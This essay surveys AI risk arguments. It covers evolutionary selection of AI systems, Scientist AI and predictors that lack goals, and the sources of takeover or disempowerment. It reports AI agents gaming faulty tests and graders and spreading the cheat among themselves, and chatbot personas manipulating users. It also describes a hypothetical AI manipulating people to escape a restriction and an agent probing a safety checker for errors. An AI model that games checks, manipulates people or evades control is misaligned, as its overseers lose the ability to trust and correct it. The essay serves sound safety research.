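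Hendrycks anticipated the point about breeding, arguing that breeders also compete and mostly select whatever keeps them competitive. If one company breeds a gentler but less useful AI, another can take its customers. Boudry and Friederich answer that flying has become much safer despite fierce competition between airlines, and that nuclear power has too. Passengers avoid airlines they think are dangerous, and regulators punish lapses. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy.

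Air crashes are a favourable case, though, because they are sudden and public and kill the airline's own customers. Competition does much less to prevent harm that arrives slowly or falls on strangers, which is why lead stayed in petrol for decades. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it has so many uses and its makers understand it so poorly, but they don't think either problem would make selection favour selfishness. They also stress that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe, since people breed fighting dogs and armies will want lethal AI.

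The argument continued in 2026 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. They object to the comparison with farm animals mainly because farmers breed for things like milk and the size of corn stalks, which don't affect whether the farmer stays in charge. Developers breed AI for intelligence, and people stay in charge of animals because they are more intelligent. Boudry, who quotes this objection in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming any harder to control. But a chess program can only choose chess moves, so this is weak evidence about systems that write software or run businesses.

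Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that breeders can judge a complex AI only by how it behaves, so tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. If a system fails disastrously once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of revealing the problem, yet 100 million uses a day would produce about 100 such failures daily. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders chose dogs by their looks and behaviour for millennia with no knowledge of genetics. That is true, but a bad litter affected only one village, and a failing AI in wide use could affect far more people.

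Both sides agree that AI systems should not be allowed to reproduce in the wild. An imperfect attempt to eradicate such systems would favour the ones best at evading it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry thinks some will probably escape eventually, by accident or through malice, and expects a long arms race with no permanent winner, as with computer viruses. He adds that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts, but selection doesn't guarantee this.

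### Would a designed optimiser simply stop?

Telmo Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, goes further than Hendrycks and argues that evolution is the only lasting source of danger. A designed AI has an explicit utility function, and a superintelligent one would eventually find a way to rewrite that function. No human safeguard could prevent this, because the AI would by definition be smarter than whoever built the safeguard.

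Menezes gives the example of an AI solving a sliding-tile puzzle. It scores 100 points for putting the tiles in order, minus one for every move. If the quickest solution takes two moves, the best possible score is 98. But if the AI can also edit its scoring formula, it can make every position worth infinity, which is more than any solution would earn. It makes that edit and then does nothing more, without ever moving the tiles.

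Menezes argues that an evolved system would not stop, because nobody wrote its goal down. The lineages that persist are those whose behaviour helps them persist, and any lineage that switched itself off would vanish. A designed superintelligence might start an evolutionary process before it found out how to edit its own goals. Paradoxically, the better its makers protected those goals, the more time it would have to start one.

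The puzzle example has a gap. An AI whose goal is to put the tiles in order would judge the proposed edit by that current goal, and would rate it badly because it would leave the tiles jumbled. The argument is much stronger for an AI whose goal is a high score, whatever happens to the tiles. Even that AI might do a lot of damage before it reached its own scoring formula.

Selection also acts on designed systems. If a model edits its goals and becomes inert, its developer will discard it and keep one that still works, so the models in use would be those that had not edited their goals. Boudry and Friederich, however, expect selection to matter less as AI becomes more intelligent, because a very intelligent AI would plan its own development rather than leave it to blind evolution.

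### Cheating that spreads

In these arguments, whole AI systems get copied, but behaviour can also be a replicator. Vaid (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and counting each working session as an agent. Reward hacking means passing by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave each agent a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions banned special treatment of the test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent could still cheat, for example by writing a program that returned the wrong answer whenever that test came up.

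Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could open a shared file that showed their teammates' submissions from the previous round and whether the system had accepted them. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

This meets Lewontin's conditions. Some agents cheat and others don't, later agents imitate earlier ones, and cheats labelled "accepted" attract more imitators. Agents copy the idea of cheating rather than the code. In the experiment where Vaid checked, every cheater had written an original program. Cheats can also spread without approval. When an AI reviewer read the submissions, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat still cheated.

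Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent always cheated. Where the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. The odds of cheating grew by about 50% in each round, ten times the 5% advantage in the worked example. Imitation doesn't explain all of this rise, because some agents cheated before any neighbour had, and seeing honest teammates fail the test also encouraged cheating.

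But the habit did not last very well. When the networks moved on to another problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In a separate experiment, agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty file. A fresh agent that took over with only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time. So the cheat persisted mainly in the shared file or the running conversation, and a company could presumably remove most of it by deleting them. Warnings from honest agents also held cheating in the networks to 12%.

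Whether the cheat spreads also depends on the model. Fourteen of the 17 experiments used only OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate's accepted cheat, so the cheat would not have spread through a team of such agents.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but cheating can also start on its own. tbreak describes a Google DeepMind study from September 2026 in which a swarm of agents worked on mathematical proofs. After the swarm had genuinely solved 37 problems, one agent found a way to fool the automatic grader. The trick spread through a shared library and helped the swarm get the other 34 problems past the grader in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected by checking the fake proofs, warning others or filing complaints, but they had no means of stopping the cheating.

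Outside such experiments, it is harder to tell what causes what. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that picked up exploits from a message board, but notes that they probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's design avoids this problem because the researcher chose what each agent saw.

### Personas that users pass on

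People can also do the copying. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez describes "personas", recurring characters that chatbots adopt in conversation. These personas claim to be sentient and talk obsessively about spirals and recursion. Lopez argues that they persuade users to act in the personas' interests, including by "awakening" more of them. Users post "seeds", texts that other people can paste into a chatbot to bring out a similar persona, and "spores", which preserve a persona so that someone can restart it later.

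If this is right, a persona could spread without any model planning it. Personas that got their users to post seeds would become more common, and the rest would disappear when their conversations ended. The harm to users varies. Lopez thinks that most cases are parasitic, but that many are fairly benign and psychosis is the exception.

Lopez looked through hundreds or perhaps thousands of accounts, mainly on Reddit, and found the same odd themes repeatedly. This is enough to show that such personas exist and that people share them, but it is much weaker evidence of selection. People who post in public about their chatbot are not typical users, and nobody knows how many others tried a seed and got nothing interesting. The personas might also share themes without having a common ancestor, because many people were talking to the same few models, which tend to drift towards the same subjects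 in long conversations.

Researchers could run a better test by giving seeds to fresh copies of a model, giving other copies texts of similar length and tone, and comparing how often the persona appeared. They could then check whether the seeds people shared most also produced the persona most often. *Persona Parasitology* makes the related criticism that most discussion of these personas has been descriptive, and asks what the comparison with parasites would predict.

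A reader of Lopez's post suggested that the users may see themselves as helping fellow sentient beings in trouble, which would be misguided altruism rather than parasitism. It could be both, since a cuckoo chick also gets its food by triggering its hosts' urge to care for young. But on the altruistic reading, the copying is done by agents with beliefs and motives, the users. The personas also depend on companies that can retrain or withdraw the underlying model, so they seem a minor threat to humanity as a whole.

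### How a whole economy might escape control

A process made up of firms and governments could do far more damage. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described one route in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). The first of its two stories concerns Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once it becomes a target. AI makes it much easier to achieve whatever people can measure. Police can measure reported crime more easily than safety, and firms can measure profit more easily than benefit to customers.

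At first the measures improve because life improves. As the systems get better at raising the numbers, they increasingly find methods that defeat the purpose, such as discouraging victims from reporting crimes or manipulating customers. People notice some of the problems and adjust the measures, and the systems then learn to satisfy the new ones. In the end human reasoning can't keep up with manipulation that trial and error is constantly improving, and people lose any real influence over where society is going. Nothing in this story seizes power. (Christiano's other story does involve systems that seek influence.)

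In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch focuses on the process rather than the systems. He calls a process "robust" and "agent-agnostic" if it leads to much the same result whichever agents carry it out, and tends to resume when someone interferes. For example, if one chief executive refuses to automate the company's management, a rival automates first and takes the company's business.

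In Critch's main example, companies hand over more and more of their work to AI until they trade mostly with one another, forming a "production web" that runs too fast for people to follow. The web isn't hostile, but its factories use up or damage things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water, farmland and eventually oxygen. By the time everyone agrees something has gone wrong, people depend on the web too much to shut it down, and they die out.

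*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Krueger and others, explains why existing institutions might not prevent this. It starts from the premise that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that neglects its population risks strikes, lost revenue and mutiny.

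If AI can do all this work more cheaply, that dependence weakens. Wages shrink as a share of income, so firms have less reason to make what ordinary people want. Governments can raise their revenue from AI companies and use machines for administration and policing, so they lose less by ignoring voters. AI also produces more of what people read and watch, which affects what they ask of firms and governments. In the past, voters could restrain companies and workers could put pressure on governments, but when all these forms of influence weaken together, people can't easily use one to restore another.

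Countries that depend on oil revenue are a partial precedent. Political scientists have long argued that rulers who don't need to tax their citizens also don't need to listen to them much. The precedent is only partial because Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, and because even oil states need people to run them.

These three accounts are arguments and stories, and no society has yet automated enough of its work to test them. If they came true, the result could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, because people would have permanently lost the ability to shape their own future.

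### People inside the process

The economy is full of agents. Managers decide to automate, investors reward them and voters choose governments. An economic process can still be "agent-agnostic", because the term means that it makes little difference which agents take part, not that the process could run without any.

Foresight also accounts for much of the speed. Suppose that firms without human oversight begin with 1% of a market and grow 5% faster each year than the others. Growth alone would take 94 years to bring them to half the market. The change could happen in a few years only if managers elsewhere foresaw it and copied those firms. Nobody plans the overall result, but it depends on managers who plan competently for their own firms' survival. A production web therefore shows that danger can arise without anyone intending it, which is a weaker claim than that danger can arise without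 agents. It also needs highly capable parts, unlike a dish of bacteria, so it doesn't show that danger can arise without intelligence.

A related objection is that the firms' owners don't want to suffocate, so if the AI systems really did what their owners wanted, the owners could ask where things were heading and tell them to stop. Critch's ending therefore seems to require either AI systems that don't obey or inform their owners, which is the ordinary alignment problem, or owners who can't coordinate. The failure to coordinate is quite believable. Every owner might prefer that all firms slow down and still refuse to slow down alone, because that would bankrupt their own firm without making anyone safer.

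States exist partly to solve such problems. They can tax automation, require human approval for certain decisions, break up companies or give every citizen a share of the profits. They have sometimes cooperated even when competition pushed the other way. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and nearly all production has since stopped. They have done much worse on carbon dioxide, although they have understood the problem for decades. The ozone-destroying chemicals were a small part of the economy and had substitutes, whereas almost the whole economy depended on fossil fuels.

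AI looks more like fossil fuels in this respect, and countries also want it for their armies. *Evolvable AI* calls for "absolute and complete" central human control over the reproduction of AI systems, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, which publicised the paper. Open-weight models already make that impossible for part of the field. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) makes the more modest proposal that regulators first agree on measurable signs that a system has become able to evolve, so that they know when to step in.

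Governments still depend on human workers, soldiers and taxpayers, which gives those people leverage over them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, that leverage will shrink as automation advances, and a government that waits for clear proof of harm before intervening may by then have little reason to act.

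## Is a powerful optimiser dangerous if it only answers questions?

Computer worms spread and automated firms trade without needing anyone's approval. A route planner only produces a route, which has no effect until a driver follows it. Several researchers have proposed building much more powerful AI that works the same way, so that people get the results of a search without creating a system that acts on those results.

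### Tools, services and Scientist AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised a research group called the Singularity Institute for assuming that advanced AI would be an agent. In his account, an agent and a "tool" such as Google Maps both work out which action would most increase some quantity, given the available data. They differ only in the next step, when an agent carries out the action and a tool displays it, along with its likely effects and some alternatives, so that the user can decide what to do.

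Drivers can check a route at a glance, but few people could check the design of a new enzyme or a program with a million lines. The further a tool's answers go beyond what its users could have worked out, the less the extra step protects them.

Drexler, whose 1986 book introduced grey goo, made a related proposal in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected superhuman abilities to come from a large collection of AI services, each doing a limited task with limited time and resources. One service might translate documents and another design circuits, while others develop new services. Together they could do whatever a single general agent could, including improving AI, but none of them would need long-term goals about the world. Some of these services would do more than answer questions; one might drive a lorry, for example.

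The most developed proposal is Scientist AI, from a group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The group's paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", meaning the range of things a system can do. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has no affordances. The paper claims that an AI needs all three to escape human control in the ways it describes, so removing any one should prevent most such disasters. Scientist AI is meant to be intelligent but have no goals and be able only to output probabilities.

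It has two parts. A world model proposes theories that explain the data $D$, and gives more weight to theories that are simple and fit well. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories. The probability of answer $Y$ to question $X$ is

$$P(Y\mid X,D)=\sum_T P(T\mid D)\,P(Y\mid X,T),$$

where $T$ runs over the theories. Suppose that two theories explain the data equally well, and that a proposed action is certainly harmful according to one and certainly harmless according to the other. The system should then report a 50% chance of harm, whereas ordinary training might produce a model that arbitrarily settles on one theory. The inference machine also keeps no memory between questions.

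If this worked, the system would have excellent beliefs and no goals, nearly the opposite of Krueger's niche-fitted policy. The claim about the three ingredients concerns only loss of control over AI; a mirror bacterium would not need intelligence or goals to be dangerous.

### How agency could return

Bengio's group acknowledges that such a system might become an agent anyway. The easiest way is for a user to ask what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. A short program can automate this loop. The questions then supply the goal and the memory, and the system can act on whatever the program controls.

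Training could also introduce goals by accident. If developers rewarded a predictor for being accurate over the long run, it might acquire the goal of making the world more predictable. To avoid this, Scientist AI learns from a fixed set of data, with no feedback from the effects of its answers.

Questions with impossible premises cause a more technical problem. The probability of $Y$ given $X$ is the probability of both divided by the probability of $X$. If $X$ is impossible, this is zero divided by zero, so the training objective allows any answer. A hidden process with its own aims could then choose answers that influence people without losing accuracy. The proposed remedy is to reject questions whose premises are contradictory or extremely unlikely.

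Finally, one of the theories might contain an agent of its own. Bengio's group considers this unlikely because longer theories get less weight. Each extra bit of description halves a theory's starting probability, so ten bits of "agentic instructions" would divide it by 1,024. But the penalty could be much smaller, because any good theory of human behaviour already has to describe goals and planning, and it might need few extra bits to reuse that description for an agent. The group says that the problem needs more research.

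In June 2025 Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea. A year later, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) gave a formal safety argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their design marks most text as something a person said, so that the system learns "somebody wrote that X is true" without having to treat X as true. They hope the system will explain what people write, including their expressions of greed or fear, without learning to imitate them.

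They then prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous})\le C\times R.$$

Suppose all possible predictors are grouped by how well they score on the training objective. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training begins, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

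Nobody has measured either number. Bengio and colleagues expect $R$ to be tiny because they consider only harms that would require many coordinated false reassurances, which a predictor is very unlikely to produce by chance. That seems reasonable for predictors picked at random. The argument for a small $C$ is weaker. Training never rewards a predictor for what its answers cause, but it might still favour dangerous predictors for some other reason. The next section covers whether training tends to produce agents.

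The proof also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, agents built on top of the predictor, or several predictors interacting. The step that separates facts from people's claims has a list of requirements but no finished algorithm. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip-maker NVIDIA had donated computing power to train and test the core components at scale.

Some existing models come close to giving probabilities that are consistent with one another, which is one property Scientist AI is meant to have. Suppose that a news source is careful with probability 0.7, and that its report is true with probability 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.4 if it is careless. The overall probability that the report is true is then $0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.4=0.75$. A model that gives these three numbers but answers 0.6 when asked directly contradicts itself. In *Latent Coherence*,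 Potash (2026) tested seven current models on problems like this, asking for each number in a separate conversation. The direct and calculated answers differed on average by 1.5 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Three other models had substantial inconsistencies that remained when Potash reworded the questions.

Larger inconsistencies were associated with larger errors in every model, so checking for inconsistencies could help catch bad answers. But consistent probabilities evidently don't stop a model from being an agent, because people already use models such as Claude Opus 5.5 to carry out long tasks.

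### Predictions that bring themselves about

A system with no goals can still change the world, because people act on its answers. In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a company builds a machine that predicts everything. Its staff gradually realise that a machine built only to be accurate might tend to make self-fulfilling predictions.

A bank run shows how this could happen. Suppose a trusted system forecasts the chance that a bank will fail this month. If it publishes 2%, depositors stay calm and the bank fails with probability 2%. If it publishes 99%, everyone withdraws their money and the bank fails with probability 99%. Both forecasts are correct once published, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the system should give.

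Scoring the system on its results could make matters worse. A common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a failure as 1 and survival as 0. A correct forecast $p$ has an average error of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.0196 for the reassuring forecast and 0.0099 for the alarming one. If developers kept whichever version of the system had the lowest error after release, they would select for the version that destroys the bank. This could happen without the system wanting anything, and without the developers or depositors intending it.

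Training on fixed data removes this pressure, but the system still has to publish one number or the other. Bengio's group suggests asking what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer. In the bank example, that would probably give the low figure. But a forecast that assumes nobody will read it can be wrong once people do. For example, a forecast of heavy traffic may keep drivers off the road. The group also suggests using a second copy of the system to judge whether releasing the answer would do harm.

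Self-fulfilling forecasts could do far more harm in a military crisis. A government told that a rival would almost certainly attack might prepare to strike first, and the rival, expecting this, might prepare to attack too, making the forecast true. But the forecast could cause a war only if the people who controlled the weapons trusted it. Human intelligence agencies can make the same mistake, and governments have some practice in doubting them. The danger would grow if governments trusted a single system much more than they have ever trusted their own analysts.

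### The paperclip script

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (Veedrac, 2022) argues that agency is not the main source of danger. It imagines a language model that predicts text very well but has no wants, has no memory between runs, and cannot think for longer than about ten human seconds at a time. A user who needs paperclips by tomorrow asks the model for the best way to get a lot of them. The model suggests buying them online. The user asks for a better way, and the model returns a short program.

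The program prompts the same model for a list of ways to get paperclips, prompts it to write code for each idea, and runs the code. The user reads the program and decides not to run it. In an alternative ending, the user does run it. The program might crash or place many unwanted orders. But one of the copies might detect that the others are badly coordinated and write code to organise them, leading to better and better versions until the whole collection behaves like a superintelligent agent.

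In Veedrac's account, the model proposes the program because an agent is an effective way to get paperclips and training made the model good at finding effective answers, not because it wants to become an agent. Forbidding the model to call itself would achieve little, since it could suggest calling a different model.

The story depends on several steps, and some are more plausible than others.

*The best answer has to be dangerous.* In the discussion under the post, Eli Tyre objected that most highly optimised outputs are harmless. For example, the most precise possible measurement of a plank is only a number on paper. Veedrac replied that a number is safe because it leaves so little room for anything else, whereas the shortest program that carries out the measurement might be dangerous. This useful distinction suggests that systems are safer if they can output only a probability. But a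 user can still get a plan from such a system by giving it thousands of candidate plans and asking how likely each is to succeed.

*The model has to find that answer.* A model that predicts text has learned what people are likely to write, and most people who want paperclips buy them. Veedrac admits that training did not aim for answers so much better than the training text, and calls it a coincidence that building a self-improving agent is such a good answer. This objection is weaker than it was in 2022, because developers now also train models by rewarding them for completing tasks, which favours effective answers over typical ones.

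The need for somebody to run the program protects people less than it did when the post appeared. One reader pointed out that hobbyists were already connecting language models directly to their computers' command lines. Today's coding agents routinely run commands that nobody has read, because reading them all would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

*The program has to work.* Many programs of this kind now exist. A typical AI agent is a loop that gets the next step from a model, carries it out and reports the result, and some agents start and manage other copies. None has turned into an unstoppable superintelligence, so the structure in the story is not enough by itself, and most of the danger must come from the model's capabilities.

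In this story, an agent exists before anyone dies. Veedrac acknowledges this, and expects that any sufficiently powerful model would kill people through agents, because very few other things could do it so reliably. The argument therefore supports the claim that a system without goals could create an agent nobody asked for, but it doesn't show that the catastrophe could happen without an agent.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, made a broader criticism in the same discussion: the post treats finding good actions and carrying them out as separate abilities, but in practice carrying out a plan requires continued thinking, because things go wrong. Veedrac replied that the model in the story does produce its actions one at a time, in response to what has happened so far. If so, the model and program together already do what an agent does, and it matters little which part is called the agent.

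### The best of 10,000

A user who asks a system how likely each of 10,000 plans is to succeed, and then picks the plan with the highest estimate, runs into Goodhart's law even if the system is completely honest. Because the estimates contain errors, the highest one is likely to be too high.

Suppose that each plan has a true value $V$, and that the system reports a score $M=V+E$, where $E$ is an error unrelated to $V$. Let both follow the standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$. The largest of 10,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.85 on average, so the best score will be about $3.85\times\sqrt2\approx5.4$. Since $V$ and $E$ vary equally, half of any score comes from real value on average:

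$$E[V\mid M=m]=\frac{m}{2}.$$

The winning plan therefore has a true value of about 2.7. That is half the 5.4 the user expected, but it still beats more than 99% of the plans, and the chance that the winner is worse than average is only about 1 in 10,000. Searching a million plans raises the best score to about 6.9 and the true value to about 3.4, so the user gets a better plan, though it falls further short of its score.

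This depends on extreme errors being as rare as extreme values. Suppose the errors instead follow a Cauchy distribution, which is also a symmetrical hump but produces huge values far more often. The top score among 10,000 plans is now typically in the thousands, and nearly all of it is error. For a large score $m$, the expected true value is roughly $2/m$, so the winner is on average less than a thousandth better than a plan picked at random. As the user considers more plans, the gain rises at first, then falls back towards zero. A bug in the scoring program could have this effect if a few plans triggered it and received absurdly high scores.

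Even then, the user has only wasted the effort of searching, because a plan with a true value near zero is an average plan, and the average plan for getting paperclips doesn't kill anybody. Selection can cause a catastrophe only if some plans are catastrophic and those plans tend to score well.

Suppose one plan in a million would be a disaster. If disasters score no better or worse than other plans, the chance of picking one is one in a million however many plans the user considers. If disasters always get the highest score, the chance rises with the number of plans considered, from about 1% with 10,000 plans to 63% with a million. The risk therefore depends less on how inaccurate the scores are than on whether the scoring favours harmful plans.

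Safety checks can have the same problem. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch, while Scientist AI estimates the likely harms before the agent may go ahead. A checker might wrongly pass one harmful plan in 1,000. This is a good record if harmful plans turn up occasionally by accident, but the checker is much less safe if an agent is searching for its mistakes. An agent that submitted 3,000 different harmful plans would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one through, if the checker's errors were independent.

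### Does extreme optimisation lead to extinction?

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, consider the claim that harmful plans do have such an advantage. They call it "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law", which holds that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, will result in human extinction. This weak version assumes unlimited optimisation. A stronger version would have to specify how much optimisation would cause extinction, which they don't attempt. They also take no position on whether even the weak version is true.

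The argument for it that they examine has four premises:

1. People can't specify exactly what they care about, because concepts such as "happiness" or "being alive" are very hard to define in physical terms.
2. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has reasons to disrupt its environment, since it can take almost anything apart and use it as a resource.
3. Enough disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on their bodies and surroundings. They would also object, which gives the agent a reason to remove them first.
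4. Restrictions on what the agent can do will fail if it is powerful enough. It might act through people, build machines to act for it, break the restrictions physically, or do something that nobody foresaw.

To illustrate the last premise, they imagine a power-seeking robot useful for answering hard questions, such as how to cure cancer. Its makers draw a chalk circle around it and tell it to stay inside. The robot might promise someone control of the Earth in return for following its instructions. Or it might give good advice about global warming that also raises international tension, until governments need it so badly that they let it out. A system that only talks can therefore be dangerous, provided it has goals.

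A system with no goals has no reason to seek resources or get round restrictions, so the second and fourth premises don't apply to it. The other two partly apply. A user's question will leave out things the user cares about, and a plan that achieves its stated aim in an extreme way may damage what people need to live. But somebody would have to carry out the plan and keep going as the damage mounted. The plan could kill everyone only if the harm stayed hidden until it was too late to stop, or happened too fast for anyone to react.

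Kovarik and colleagues then ask what a theoretical model needs before we can use it to evaluate the argument. They compare this to a debate over whether a rocket aimed at the Moon will miss because the Moon moves. A model of the flight doesn't have to be accurate in every detail, but it must include the Moon's motion to help settle the debate.

By the same reasoning, a useful model of extinction risk can't treat human values as simple labels, such as two buttons marked "help" and "harm". It must let the agent take apart nearly everything in the environment, and it must include an outcome that represents human extinction. It must also include at least one of the ways round restrictions, for example by containing other agents who respond flexibly to what the AI does. Its designers must have tried to make it resemble the real world. The selection example above fails most of these conditions,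 so although it can show how errors affect a choice, it can't show whether extreme choices kill people.

Each condition makes a model more complicated, but a rigorous proof requires a model simple enough for experts to find the best strategies and show that they are the best. The real world meets all the other conditions but is too complicated for anyone to solve in this way. Experiments can't easily replace a proof, because testing the claim directly would mean building the kind of system that might kill everyone. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that the risk, if it exists, might be "invisible" to current scientific methods, but they think researchers could learn something by splitting the problem into parts and studying each in a simpler model.

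That conclusion supports neither side. A lack of proof that extreme optimisation kills people is weak evidence of safety if such proof could not be obtained anyway, but the difficulty of testing a claim is no reason to believe it.

### People who supply the goals

People with harmful goals can use a system that has no goals of its own. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, define misuse as people deliberately using AI to cause harm, and note that the system may work exactly as its designers intended. Bengio's group lists ways to misuse a Scientist AI, including designing biological weapons and writing propaganda tailored to particular voters.

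People could also misuse a question-answering system to create mindless dangers such as grey goo or mirror bacteria. The main obstacle at present is that the work is too difficult for anybody, but a system that could explain every step would make it possible for many people. If only one person in 100 million would deliberately release such a thing, that would still be 80 people worldwide.

Someone could also cause an existential catastrophe without wanting anyone to die. If a small group used such a system to seize power permanently, humanity might survive but lose most of its potential.

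In these cases people supply the agency, as they do with a nuclear weapon. Misuse still matters a great deal for safety, because making AI non-agentic does nothing to prevent it. But the need for people gives defenders some opportunities to intervene, because people have to sleep, buy materials and talk to their accomplices, and can direct only so many operations at once.

A guardrail that withholds dangerous answers would help as long as the developer controlled the system, but anyone who obtained a copy of the model could run it without the guardrail. According to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), Bengio accepts that even a safe method could do harm in the wrong hands and says it also needs strong governance.

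Most people who turn a tool into an agent will have ordinary commercial reasons. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and the AI needs one minute to do each step and a person needs ten minutes to check it. The task takes more than 18 hours with the checks and an hour and 40 minutes without them. The time saved gives firms a strong reason to drop the checks, as in Hendrycks's scenario.

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents will also be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and which calculations to spend time on, so it learns faster. If this is right, a company that built only tools would fall behind in ability as well as speed.

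Bengio's group replies that science, at least, doesn't need agents. AI has already transformed the prediction of protein structures without pursuing goals in the world. Scientist AI could also suggest the experiment that would best distinguish between the leading theories, and people could decide whether to run it. This would provide some of the advantage Branwen described, though more slowly.

So far the market has preferred agents. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reported when LawZero launched that OpenAI and Google were investing heavily in agents to create virtual employees. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* cites an estimate that human-level AI would be worth around 10 quadrillion dollars, many times what anyone has invested so far. Even LawZero doesn't intend to stop at answering questions. Its *An AI that Predicts but has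 no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes current research into "agentic extensions", in which separate code would take the actions and the predictor would block any that looked too harmful. The system's safety would then depend on how well the predictor judged plans that another part of the system had searched for, a case the 2026 proof doesn't cover.

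## Do capable systems become rational anyway?

Krueger's biased superintelligence would be a lasting danger only if a system could become very capable and keep its biases. But according to the convergent rationality thesis, AI systems tend to become more rational and goal-seeking as they become more capable, even if nobody designs them to. If so, a powerful system's irrationality would be temporary, and a system built without goals might develop them.

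Krueger, who gave the thesis its name, suspected that it lay behind many disagreements about AI risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety groups, seemed to believe it strongly, while many machine-learning researchers thought it came from treating machines as people. The thesis matters in practice because one way to make an AI safer is to limit it on purpose, for instance by making it care only about the immediate future. If the thesis is true, such limits could fail even when every developer acts in good faith. (This is separate from the commercial pressure to turn tools into agents, which Krueger considered the larger source of risk.)

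### Omohundro's argument

The classic argument that capable systems become rational is *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something counteracts them. A system with goals has reason to study how it works and improve itself, and it will then find that its goals conflict. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) gives the example of a chess program that should also play checkers, and so has to decide which game matters more at any moment. A utility function settles such conflicts by giving every outcome a number. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to adopt a utility function, protect it from change, and behave more and more like the rational agents of economic theory.

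The usual argument that a system would be better off with a utility function is the "money pump". Suppose a system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap something for a thing it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers C, and the system pays $1 to swap. It then pays $1 to swap C for B, and another $1 to swap B for A. It now has what it started with and is $3 poorer, although in every trade it preferred what it got to what it gave up. After 100 rounds it has lost $300.

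No utility function can describe these preferences, because A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. A system that maximised a utility function would never go round the loop. So it seems that a system smart enough to notice its losses would fix its preferences, and that a system that didn't would lose out to one that did.

The example relies on somebody offering the trades. A loop does the system no harm if nobody exploits it, so the pressure to remove it depends on the system's surroundings. Training can also create that pressure, because a system that wastes effort going round in circles will score worse on most tasks, and training will tend to correct it. But training can only correct loops that affect the score.

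### Shah and Thornley on the theorems

Rohin Shah accepted that such arguments describe how an agent with goals should reason, but denied that they show an advanced AI will have goals in any worrying sense. As Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, argued, any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Take a robot that lies on the floor and twitches. Let $h$ be a complete history of the world, and define

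$$U(h)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the robot makes exactly its usual twitches in } h,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Even a twitching robot perfectly maximises some utility function, so we can't tell whether an AI will seek resources or resist being switched off just from knowing that it is a utility maximiser.

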